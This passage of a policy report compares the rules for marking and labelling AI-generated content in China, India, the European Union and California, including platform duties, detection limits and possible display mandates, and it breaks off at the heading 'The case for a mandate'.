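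Platforms could measure the effect of their labels directly, because only they can vary the labels in the real feed, which outside researchers can only imitate. Instagram could show the same labelled posts to two random groups of users, with "AI info" in its present position for one group and "AI-generated" across the picture for the other. It could then compare how often each group shares or reports the posts, and use a one-question survey in the app to ask some users in both groups whether they thought the event shown had happened.

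## Marking and labelling duties in China, India and the European Union

Platforms adopted most of the labels described so far voluntarily. Since September 2025, China, India and the European Union have each made some marking or labelling compulsory, but for different companies. China and India require platforms to look for AI content and show a notice on it. The EU requires AI providers to mark what their systems produce and professional users to label deepfakes. It only encourages platforms to pass this information on to viewers.

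### China's three notices

Before China wrote its labelling rules, fake videos circulated in which Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, seemed to complain about traffic jams and insult people. According to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the videos drew more than 120 million views, and Lei spoke about the abuse of face-swapping and voice imitation during the 2025 session of the National People's Congress. The government issued its labelling measures that March, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) is an unofficial English translation of the measures.

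The measures define an "explicit" label as a notice that people can see or hear, and an "implicit" label as a hidden mark in the file's data. Providers must put an implicit label in the metadata of every file they generate, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Providers of certain services must also add an explicit label, which has to stay in the file when someone downloads it. Those services are listed in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), an earlier regulation on "deep synthesis" such as face-swapping. A user can ask for a copy without the explicit label, and the provider may agree if it explains the user's duties and keeps a log for at least six months. This exception doesn't cover the implicit label.

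The measures only encourage watermarks, so the compulsory mark is the one that apps most easily strip.

Article 6 sets out what a platform must do when someone posts a file:

| What the platform finds | What the notice must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden mark in the file's metadata | The content is synthetic |
| No hidden mark, but the uploader declares AI content | The content might be synthetic |
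| No hidden mark and no declaration, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI | Someone suspects that the content is synthetic |
| None of these | No notice required |

An uploader's own admission leads to a weaker notice than metadata does, which is odd because people rarely have a reason to pass off a genuine video as a fake. The measures don't require providers to sign the hidden mark, so anyone with a metadata editor could add one to a real video and make it receive the most definite of the three notices, although Article 10 forbids people to fabricate marks maliciously.

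When a file arrives with no mark and no declaration, the notice depends on the platform's own detection. The measures set no standard for how accurate or thorough this detection must be, so a platform with a poor classifier would show few notices. The hedged wording suits a classifier, because a mistaken "suspected" label harms an honest photographer less than a mistaken "AI-generated" one.

A platform that shows one of the three notices must also write its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata. The next service to receive the file can read this information if the metadata survives. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the technical standard for making both kinds of label.

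Users must declare AI content when they post it and use the platform's labelling tool. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or hide a mark, or supply tools for doing so. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content and check their labelling materials.

The measures set no fines of their own. Under Article 13, the regulators for the internet, telecommunications, policing and broadcasting handle violations under other laws. The measures also do not set a share of AI content that a platform must catch, so a regulator would have to judge case by case whether a platform had done enough.

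The Chinese mark has had little effect abroad so far. It is presumably the AIGC metadata field in Kling's files, and platforms rarely labelled those files in the September 2026 upload test.

### India's declaration and check

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended the country's rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026 to cover what it calls synthetically generated information, and gave companies ten days to comply. An intermediary is, broadly, anyone who receives, stores or sends information on behalf of someone else, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. The ministry had published a draft in October 2025, and according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, it then narrowed the definition of synthetically generated information to leave out routine and good-faith uses.

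In India, the heaviest duties fall on "significant social media intermediaries", platforms with more than five million registered users in the country. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, these platforms must require uploaders to declare synthetic content, check that the declarations are accurate, and make sure that synthetic content is labelled.

According to the legal database SCC Online (2026), India's rules require visual content to carry a clear and noticeable label stating that AI generated it, and audio to begin with a spoken disclosure. Where technically feasible, the company must also embed permanent metadata or a unique identifier that shows which platform or tool made the content. Platforms must not let users remove or hide the label or the metadata. According to the Data Security Council of India's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), the labelling duty applies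 to intermediaries that offer tools for creating synthetic content as well as those that spread it.

As written, India's rule goes further than China's because it requires platforms to check what uploaders declare. This is difficult mainly when an uploader denies that a picture is fake, either to deceive or because they don't know. The platform can look for a manifest or a watermark, but if it finds neither, it must rely on a classifier.

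When uploaders honestly declare synthetic images, a smaller share of the detector's flags on the remaining images is correct. In the earlier invented example, 20,000 of a million images were synthetic, and about 28% of the detector's flags were correct. If the uploaders of half those synthetic images declare them, 10,000 synthetic images remain among 990,000 undeclared ones. The detector flags 9,500 of them, along with 49,000 genuine pictures, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. India has no equivalent of China's "suspected" notice, so a platform there that follows its detector has to label all 49,000 genuine pictures as synthetic.

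India's Information Technology Act shields intermediaries from liability for what their users post, provided they observe the due diligence set out in the rules. That due diligence now includes the labelling duties, so a platform that ignores them risks losing its protection. Labelling a real photograph by mistake carries no comparable risk, which gives platforms a reason to label too much.

Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes another change, which requires platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of someone flagging it in the way the rules set out. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, reports that the rules on unlawful content now expressly cover synthetic material. Three hours leaves little time for specialist analysis like that which WITNESS arranges for doubtful files, so platforms will probably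 have to rely on automated tools or remove the content to be safe.

### What Europe requires of AI providers

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains the Act's transparency duties. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a format that software can read, and to make sure the content can be detected as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires "deployers", mostly organisations and people who use AI in their work, to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

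Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, but deployers got no extra time to start labelling deepfakes.

Most of the generators that journalists and academics tested in August and September 2026 were therefore probably still in their transition period. The researchers found no machine-readable mark in the two files from the video generator Luma. Luma was probably not yet breaking the EU rule, but it is now if its output still has no mark.

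A provider that marks its files but offers no means of detection doesn't comply. The guidelines require that people who may come across the content have access to a tool that gives a result they can read. Indicator's August finding that seven of thirteen AI companies seemed to have no dedicated public detector is therefore more important now than it was then.

The European Commission wants these tools to follow public industry standards so that anyone can build a detector, ideally one that runs on a person's own device. Where no standard exists yet, as with watermarks, a provider may use its own detector, another company's, or one that several providers share, as long as it works with other providers' detectors. This arrangement is meant to last only until there is a common standard. The closest existing example of a shared detector is Google's public website, which reads watermarks from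 four companies.

The guidelines call for a common detector that is secure and can run locally, but they don't explain how to keep attackers from extracting a watermark detector from a phone and testing edits against it.

Article 50(5) requires companies to give people the information clearly, at the latest when they are first exposed to the content. For hidden marks, the guidelines interpret "first exposure" as the moment when someone opens the detection tool to verify a piece of content. On this reading, a person who scrolls past a fake without suspecting anything has no right to be told. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but it is hard to see what else a provider could do, since it doesn't control the screen where its output appears.

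The European Union doesn't require providers to mark minor edits. The European Commission's examples are colour correction, noise removal, blurring faces and removing a background. Providers do have to mark an edit that inserts or removes a person or object in a way that changes a picture's meaning. When Instagram put its "AI Content" label on pictures after photographers used a background remover, it was therefore following its own practice, not a European requirement.

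Providers also don't have to record a file's full history, and Article 50 doesn't require cameras to sign genuine photographs. Open-source systems are not exempt from the marking duty, but the duty will be hard to enforce when people run a generator on their own computers and can switch the marking off.

### Who has to label a deepfake

Under the AI Act, a deepfake must resemble existing people, places or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist. An AI video of a politician giving a speech is a deepfake, but an AI picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Content can be a deepfake even if its maker didn't intend to deceive anyone. Obvious satire and fiction still need a disclosure, but the maker can place it where it doesn't spoil the work.

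Deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice and understand the label without using a tool or taking any special action. A deployer may use a large platform's own labelling feature, but the resulting label must be clear. An advertiser whose Instagram label appeared only in the post's description, as many did in late summer 2026, would probably not have met the requirement. The words "AI info" are also a weak way to disclose that AI generated or altered something.

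The largest gap is personal use. The AI Act excludes people who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the guidelines give the example of deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. The draft guidelines were narrower, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law, and would not have exempted someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The final text has no such limit in its discussion of personal use.

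Someone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, so an influencer with sponsors has to label a deepfake, while a hobbyist with the same number of followers doesn't. The provider of the tool must mark the file in both cases. In the guidelines' example, a family Christmas card with deepfakes on it needs the provider's hidden mark but no visible label from the family.

WhatsApp's labelling rule for channel administrators is stricter than Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires no label from private individuals or for small retouches.

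National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises a system when the same company group also built the underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation.

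### The code of practice and who signed it

Article 50(2) requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", which could mean many things. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a code that makes this more concrete on 10 June 2026. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies choose whether to sign it. It has one section for providers and one for deployers. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the code grades its measures by wording, so signatories "will" take some steps, are "encouraged" to take others and "may" take the rest.

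Providers who sign the code commit to marking content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata records whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and includes a time-stamp if the system has a clock. IPTC points out that C2PA's format is the only technology that meets the criteria for the metadata, although the code doesn't name it. Fingerprints and logs of generated output are optional, and PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, reports that under the code they are not enough on their own.

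Each layer makes up for the other's weaknesses, as in a durable credential. Requiring both is stricter than China's rule, which makes only unsigned metadata compulsory. If a provider followed only the Chinese rule, the first upload would often remove its mark.

The EU has published a set of icons that deployers may use. Kontentino, which makes software for managing social media posts, describes three versions: a basic "AI" icon to accompany the deployer's own text, "AI Generated" for wholly synthetic content, and "AI Modified" for real content that AI turned into a deepfake. The last two separate synthetic content from altered real content, which Meta's "Made with AI" label did not do in 2024. Viewers will learn the distinction only if platforms and publishers use the same icons, and the code does not require platforms to replace their own.

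By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission's list. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed as providers. The deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images, several Lithuanian and Greek news sites and the National Bank of Romania.

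TikTok, X, xAI, Apple, Amazon, Adobe, ElevenLabs, Midjourney and Luma were not on the list of signatories, but some of them already do much of what the code requires. Adobe helped to found C2PA, and Massin (2026), who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, names Apple and ElevenLabs among Google's partners on AI transparency. A company's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that it leaves its output unmarked.

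The European Commission says in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Other companies must show that their own methods are adequate and may get more requests for information. But the July regulation notes that codes of this kind do not create a legal presumption that a company conforms to the Act.

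Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presents Meta's decision to sign as a continuation of the labelling policy it announced in February 2024. But the section that Meta signed covers how the company, as the maker of Meta AI, marks and detects its own AI output. It doesn't commit Instagram, which Meta owns, to showing a label on a video made with another company's generator.

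### What European platforms must do

Under the guidelines, a platform that only hosts other people's posts is not a deployer, because it didn't decide to use AI to make them. Platforms are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but one that strips the manifest from every upload and shows no label doesn't break Article 50. From January 2027, by contrast, California will require large platforms to make provenance data available to users.

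The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, adds a duty for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. One possible measure listed in Article 35 is to make sure that users can recognise deceptive generated or manipulated media through "prominent markings", and to give users an easy way to label it themselves.

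This measure covers more content than Article 50 because it applies whatever tool someone used. The looped video of President Biden that led to Meta's AI labels involved no AI, so Article 50 would not apply to it, but a platform could reasonably label it under the Digital Services Act.

Labelling is only one of the measures a platform can choose, however. To fine Instagram, a regulator would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate for the risk, not just that one deepfake had no label. Studies such as one that found platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes in a sample of ordinary feeds could help it make that case. The fine could reach 6% of the platform's worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum percentage for a marking offence.

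The Commission enforces both laws where an AI system is built into a very large platform, as Grok is into X, so it can examine both how X marks Grok's pictures and how X handles the risks of showing them. But under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Commission may use information from one investigation in the other only if the company agrees.

### One reposted video under three sets of rules

Suppose an AI-generated video shows a dam collapsing above a real town. A woman who lives nearby receives it in a private chat, believes it and posts it on a large social platform to warn her neighbours. She has never used an AI tool and ticks no disclosure box, and the post has no label. The messaging app removed the metadata, but the generator's watermark is still in the video frames.

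| | China | India | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to mark the video? | The AI provider, in the metadata | The service that offered the AI tool, where technically feasible | The AI provider |
| Must the woman declare it? | Yes | The platform must ask her | No |
| Must the platform check it? | Yes, starting with the metadata | Yes, it must verify her answer | No specific duty |
| What must viewers see? | A "suspected" notice if the platform detects traces of AI | A label if the platform finds that AI made it | Nothing |
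| What if the platform does nothing? | Regulators can act under other laws | It can lose its protection from liability | The AI Act does not apply to it; the Digital Services Act might, if the platform's measures as a whole are inadequate |

In China, the woman breaks Article 10 by posting the video without a declaration, and the article has no exception for people who don't know a video is synthetic. The metadata check finds nothing, so the platform has to find traces of AI in the video itself. The watermark could count as one if the platform has a detector that reads it. Viewers would then see a notice that the video is "suspected" to be synthetic, although detecting a watermark is much stronger evidence than that word suggests.

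In India the platform asks the woman whether the video is synthetic, and she honestly answers "no". The rule then requires the platform to check her answer. If it can read the watermark, it will label the video on good evidence. If it can't, it depends on a classifier, and detectors that mostly look for faces are little use on a video of a collapsing dam. Viewers in China and India may therefore see no notice, even though both countries require the platform to check.

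In the EU, nobody has to tell the woman's neighbours that the video was made with AI. The provider met its duty when it marked the file and offered a detection tool. The woman isn't a deployer, because she didn't use AI, and neither is the platform. If a private person made the video, that person had no duty to label it. The neighbours' main legal protection is that they can save the video and upload it to the provider's detector, if they become suspicious and can work out which company's tool to try.

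If the metadata had survived, a Chinese platform would have had to show its most definite notice, and an Indian platform could easily have verified the woman's answer. The European platform would still have had no duty under the AI Act to read the mark or show the result. So better marking, which is the main aim of Article 50 and the code, would not by itself put a label on this video.

If an advertising agency had made the video to publicise a disaster film, the agency would have had to disclose that the video was made with AI. The woman's neighbours would have seen the disclosure only if the agency had put it in the picture itself. A label added with a platform's disclosure tool would not go with the video when somebody saved it and sent it to a friend.

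A European viewer might still see a label, because Instagram, TikTok and YouTube label some AI content under their own rules. But the woman's copy had already lost its metadata in a messaging app, so it would be less likely to be labelled than the fresh files in September's upload test.

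## California's display duty from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to check posted files for provenance data, show viewers what it contains and keep it with the file. The European Union lets platforms ignore the marks in the files people post. Under California's law, platforms only have to pass on the provenance data in a file, so a picture without any needs no AI label, whereas China and India ask platforms to judge for themselves whether AI made a picture.

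The California AI Transparency Act has grown through four statutes:

| Statute | Became law | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | 2024 | Requires AI providers to add hidden marks and offer a free detection tool |
| AB 853 | 13 October 2025 | Adds duties for platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and phones |
| AB 2713 | 30 September 2026 | Rewrites the platform duties before they start |
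| SB 1000 | 30 September 2026 | Rewrites the provider duties, with immediate effect |

The provider duties took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that the state delayed them partly to match the European date. Washington state has passed a similar law, and New York was considering one in August.

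### What AI providers must add

SB 942 applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, according to the bill text published by CalMatters (2026), so SB 942 now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California.

Providers must put a "latent disclosure", or hidden mark, in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" and work with widely recognised industry standards. Metadata in C2PA's format follows such a standard but is easy to remove, while a company's own watermark is hard to remove but may not follow a shared standard. A provider therefore probably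 needs both, as under the EU's code of practice, although California requires only what is technically feasible.

SB 1000 lists minor modifications that need no mark, including cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes to brightness or colour. The list leaves out blurring faces and removing a background, which the European Commission treats as minor. An AI background remover may therefore have to mark a photograph in California but not in Europe.

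The free tool must accept an upload or a web address, report any provenance data that doesn't identify a user, and let people call it from other software. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that a provider may now send users to another company's tool instead. A shared detector such as Google's could serve several providers if it met the other conditions.

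SB 1000 also ended the requirement to offer users a visible label, which the law called a "manifest disclosure". Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) records an objection from the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which considers visible labels the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Ending the requirement probably did little harm, because the label was optional for users and someone planning to deceive would have declined it. The label experiments support Becker's argument, but it applies equally to the notices that platforms must show from January.

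His other reason was a mismatch between the earlier statutes. SB 942 let providers use any kind of mark, but AB 853 required platforms to read a mark only if it followed a recognised standard, so a provider could have complied with a mark that no platform had to read. SB 1000 reduces this mismatch but doesn't fully remove it. Providers must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but platforms need only read data that fits specifications from "an established standards-setting body". A watermark that many companies share might meet the first requirement but not the second.

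If the provider of an AI generator learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A licensee who receives a warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. From January, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host one that doesn't add the marks. This rule seems to allow models that come with marking switched on but let users switch it off after downloading them.

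Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems that mainly serve as assistive technology. Disability Rights California had pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voices, and that marking their speech could mislabel it as synthetic and reveal a disability. From 2029, the hidden mark must record whether the system is assistive technology, which could also reveal a disability.

### What camera and phone makers must add from 2028

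The camera rule, as given in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), covers devices, including phones and voice recorders, that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. These devices must by default embed a hidden mark with the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. The rule describes the mark as an option for the user, so owners can presumably turn it off.

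Existing devices are exempt, and the wording suggests that a phone model launched in 2027 could stay on sale in 2028 without signing anything. Because people keep phones for years, most photographs will probably remain unsigned well after the rule takes effect.

The Pixel 10 already does most of what the rule requires. Apple's Reference Image doesn't, because the photographer has to turn it on. Apple also uses its own format, so a platform would probably have no duty to read a reference image unless Apple made the format work with a recognised standard.

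### What a platform must do with the file

GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text of the platform section. A large platform must:

1. detect whether provenance data is "embedded into, attached to, or otherwise associated with" the content;
2. indicate whether that data identifies the content as captured by a device, or as generated or substantially altered by AI;
3. make details "clearly and conspicuously available", including whether there is any provenance data or digital signature, and the name of the AI system or device;
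4. let users inspect the data in the app, through a link to another site, or by downloading it;
5. avoid knowingly stripping the data or a digital signature, as far as is technically feasible, from content that people upload, see or download on the platform.

AB 2713 passed both houses without a vote against it. Its supporters included the Motion Picture Association and the Recording Industry Association of America, which had an interest in the fourth duty. AB 853 had let a platform meet that duty by allowing people to download the post with its data attached. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), copyright owners had complained privately that this would help piracy. Buffy Wicks, who wrote both bills, first proposed making such downloads subject to federal copyright law. The committee went further, replacing the download of the post with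 a download of the data alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content.

This protects films and songs but makes the third option much less useful to a sceptical viewer, because someone who has only the data can read the record but cannot test it against the file. A platform may choose any of the three options.

The phrase "otherwise associated with" is also new. It appears to cover durable credentials, which would help with pictures that lost their metadata before upload, but the law doesn't specify how thoroughly a platform must search. Querying every registered watermarking system for each upload would be expensive on a large platform.

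An amendment of 21 August 2026 narrowed the second duty. According to the versions published by CalMatters, the spring draft required an interface that reliably indicated "whether content was generated or substantially altered" by AI. A court could have read this as a duty to determine whether AI had in fact done so, with a classifier if necessary. The final text requires only an indication of what the data or signature identifies the content as.

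AB 2713 also exempts platforms from all duties for marks that neither follow nor work with widely adopted specifications from a standards body. AB 853 had applied a similar limit to only some of the duties. AB 2713 doesn't name a standard, though C2PA's is the obvious candidate. SynthID is proprietary, so platforms probably don't have to read a SynthID watermark when it is the only mark, even though it is the mark most likely to survive on a reposted fake.

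The ban on stripping could have a larger effect than the display rule, because platforms now routinely discard manifests when they compress pictures. Platforms will find it difficult to argue that keeping the record is infeasible, since C2PA's format lets them re-sign the smaller copies. A platform that has read the published audits can also hardly claim not to know that its software removes manifests.

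The act is less clear about personal information. Its ban on stripping covers "system provenance data", which by definition cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, so a platform may remove a photographer's name or location. But the ban also covers digital signatures, which the act defines as identifying "the user or entity" that vouches for the information. The exception that excuses platforms from maintaining or displaying personal information applies to the first four duties, not to the ban. A platform that removes a photographer's personal signature to protect their privacy might therefore break the law.

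### Which services count as large platforms

The act's definition of a large online platform covers "public-facing" social media, file-sharing platforms, mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines. The service must distribute content to people who didn't create it and must have had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months. The act doesn't specify whether those users must be in California or whether a service has to exceed two million every month. These questions hardly matter for Instagram or TikTok, but they could decide whether the law covers a mid-sized forum.

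The definition includes search engines, so Google Search will have to show the provenance data of pictures in its results. Google had already planned to read Content Credentials in Search when a user asks about a picture, but the law requires the information to be conspicuous to everyone. The definition doesn't include browsers or news websites.

A mass messaging platform is a direct messaging service that lets users send content to more than 100 people at once. An app that capped its groups at 100 people would fall outside the definition, unless forwarding one picture to several groups at once also counts. The act also excludes telecommunications services, which might let companies argue that messages sent through phone carriers are exempt.

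### Four pictures in January 2027

The table applies the text to two flood images. One is a Pixel 10 photo whose manifest is intact when the sender selects the photo, and the other is AI-generated and has no mark. Every service in the table has more than two million monthly users.

| Picture | Does the law apply? | What the viewer should get | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed photo in a public feed | Yes | A notice that a camera captured it, the camera's name and a way to inspect the record | Whether information behind a tap is conspicuous enough |
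| Same photo in a 150-person group | Probably | The same | Whether a private chat app is "public-facing" |
| Same photo in a one-to-one chat | Probably, if the app also allows groups of more than 100 | The same | Whether a rule for mass messaging covers a message to one person |
| AI picture with no mark in a public feed | Yes, but there is little to show | At most, a notice that the picture has no provenance data | Whether the platform must show that notice |

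The signed photograph would look different from an unsigned one in Instagram's feed for the first time, since Instagram showed no camera labels in late summer 2026. How different depends on the interpretation of "clearly and conspicuously available". A strict reading requires the words "captured with a camera" next to the picture, while a looser one requires only an easily visible icon that opens a panel. Very few people tap Instagram's "AI info" label, so under the looser reading hardly anyone would see the camera's name.

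It is also unclear whether the platform must check the signature. The interface has to indicate "reliably" how the data identifies the content, which could mean that the platform must validate the manifest or only that it must report the contents accurately. Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and under the second meaning a platform could present that image as a real photograph.

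The app used by the 150-person group meets the test for mass messaging because it allows groups of that size. It can also be considered "public-facing" because anyone can join it, though a company could object that the term applies to every service on the list and that a private chat isn't public. If "public-facing" excluded private messages, the category of mass messaging platforms would cover very little.

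End-to-end encryption doesn't clearly excuse the company from the detection duty, because the app on the recipient's phone can read the manifest even though the server can't. The ban on stripping has an exception for technical difficulty, but the detection duty doesn't. Many chat apps compress photos on the sender's phone, so the company could argue that the manifest was already lost before anyone "uploaded" the content. That argument is weak when the company's own app did the compressing.

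Whether the duty covers one-to-one chats depends on how literally a court reads the definition, which is based on what the app allows, not on how many people receive a particular message. Read literally, it requires the notice when two friends chat on an app that allows large groups, but not when they chat on an app that limits groups to 50. A court might instead decide that the legislature meant to cover mass distribution and exclude private conversations. A company relying on that reading would have to treat the same photo differently in two chats in the same app, which is probably harder than showing the notice everywhere.

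The platform doesn't have to label the unmarked AI picture as AI. The provider may have broken the law by not marking it, or may have marked it properly before someone removed the mark. The act puts no duty on the person who posts, so a Californian who strips the marks from a fake doesn't violate it, whereas Chinese law forbids malicious removal.

Read literally, though, the third duty also covers content without data, because the platform must make available "whether" there is any. If that means a notice on every picture without a record, almost every post would carry one. These notices might correct the impression that unlabelled pictures are authentic, but they could also make ordinary photographs look suspicious. Platforms will probably read the duty as covering only content with data, and nothing in the act clearly rules out that reading.

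### Penalties

A provider, platform or device maker owes $5,000 per violation, and each day in violation counts separately. The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the money and recover legal costs if they win. The act does not give viewers the right to sue. An early draft of AB 2713 would have raised the amount to $5,500, but Wicks dropped the increase. The penalty for falsely describing an AI system as assistive technology is $50,000 a day.

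The law's text doesn't make clear whether a platform that fails to show the data on 10,000 pictures in one day commits one violation or 10,000. If it commits one, ignoring the law for a year would cost about $1.8 million, a trivial sum for a company such as Meta and far less than the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act. If each picture counts, one day would cost $50 million.

### Compliance plans and legal challenges

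No large platform seems to have announced how it will meet the January duties. When the provider duties began in August, Meta and Google didn't answer Piedmont Exedra's questions about whether they were complying.

LinkedIn's current design is probably the closest to what the law requires, since its "CR" badge opens the provenance record. But LinkedIn will have to stop stripping metadata from the images it displays, if it can. TikTok and X are further from compliance. In September both failed to label some test files that had readable manifests, and from January each such failure could be a violation. Meta's disclosure rule of 2 December covers what uploaders must declare, so it doesn't meet the duty to show a file's provenance data.

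Nobody seems to have challenged the act in court yet, but other Californian disclosure laws have drawn lawsuits. xAI asked a federal court to block a law that makes AI companies disclose what they train their models on. The court refused, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defence of that decision on appeal. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, is suing over mental health warnings on social media. It argues that the state cannot force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

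The provenance duty should be easier to defend than the health warnings, because the platform passes on facts from the file rather than a message the state wrote, but a court could still block it. Courts have blocked two California laws on election deepfakes, one of which required platforms to remove or label certain content before an election.

The federal government may also oppose California's act. President Trump issued an executive order calling for a single national AI standard in place of different state laws. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a task force on 9 January to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March, but the department had not published its evaluation as of June, so it was unclear whether California's act would be among them.

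## Whether the law should require a check at the point of display

California's display duty combines requirements that a legislature could adopt separately. A law could make services keep the provenance record in a file, show it to viewers who ask, or turn it into a label that everyone sees. It could also place these duties on the companies that make phone operating systems and web browsers.

### Four possible mandates

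| Mandate | Who bears the duty | What it would catch | What it would miss | In encrypted chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the mark intact | Every service that copies or converts files | Records that compression now destroys | Viewers who never check; screenshots | Works if the sender's app signs the smaller copy before encrypting it |
| Show provenance on request | Platforms and apps that display content | Marked content that somebody already doubts | Everyone who doesn't ask | Works for manifests, which the recipient's phone can read; harder for watermarks |
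| Label automatically | Platforms and apps that display content | Marked content in front of people who suspect nothing | Files that lost their marks on the way | Works for manifests; a classifier would burden the phone |
| Build the check into the system or browser | Apple, Google, Microsoft and other makers | Marked content in any app or on any web page | Records that an app discards before the system sees the file | Works after decryption, but the software would be examining private pictures |

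None of the four would find a fake that never had a mark, unless the law also required classifiers.

A duty to keep marks is not simple, because cropping or compressing a picture invalidates its manifest. WITNESS (2026) told California's legislature in August that failing to replace a credential broken in this way is among the most common ways files lose their provenance on major platforms. It proposed that when an AI provider's own system makes a small edit, the system should write a new record that links back to the original. A law could put the same duty on platforms and chat apps. Otherwise a company could compress a picture, discard the broken record and argue that it had nothing valid left to keep.

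Showing provenance on request costs little but, like Google's watermark check, mostly serves people who already have doubts.

Automatic labels also reach people who have no doubts, but the law has to specify what the label describes. The law firm RPC's summary, *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*, distinguishes "process-based" labels, which explain how someone made the content, from "impact-based" ones, which flag content that could mislead or cause harm. Software can often read process-based labels from a signed record, but someone has to judge whether a post needs an impact-based one. A government that orders platforms to make that judgment comes close to ordering them to rule on what is true.

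An operating system could check pictures in every app, including small services that a platform law exempts. Google's Circle to Search works from the picture on the screen, so a check built the same way could find a watermark but not a manifest, which is in the file. For the system to check manifests, the law would also have to make apps give it the file or its record. A browser downloads the file, so it could validate manifests on news sites, which California's definition leaves out. It could not check pictures inside the Instagram or TikTok app.

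Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, compares the adoption of C2PA to the web's move from HTTP to HTTPS, the encrypted connection that banks use. He argues that people would be suspicious of a bank whose website loaded over plain HTTP. *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, replies that he is missing the more important half of the problem. The two cases do differ in an important way, because a browser connects directly to the bank, while a picture usually reaches the viewer through copies that strangers have made. A warning about plain HTTP is also useful only because nearly every bank has switched. Most genuine photographs are still unsigned, so a browser would do better to mark the signed ones than to warn about the rest.

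The invented shares used earlier, under which about 11% of AI images ended up informing their viewers, allow a rough comparison of the designs. Perfect preservation alone would raise that figure to 16%, perfect display alone to 19%, and both together to 27%, a larger gain than the sum of the separate gains. If every image that still had its mark offered a panel, but only one viewer in 100 opened it, the figure would be about 0.6%. If the real numbers are anything like these, a legislature that can pass only one rule should choose display, and one that can pass two should add preservation.

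### The case for a mandate

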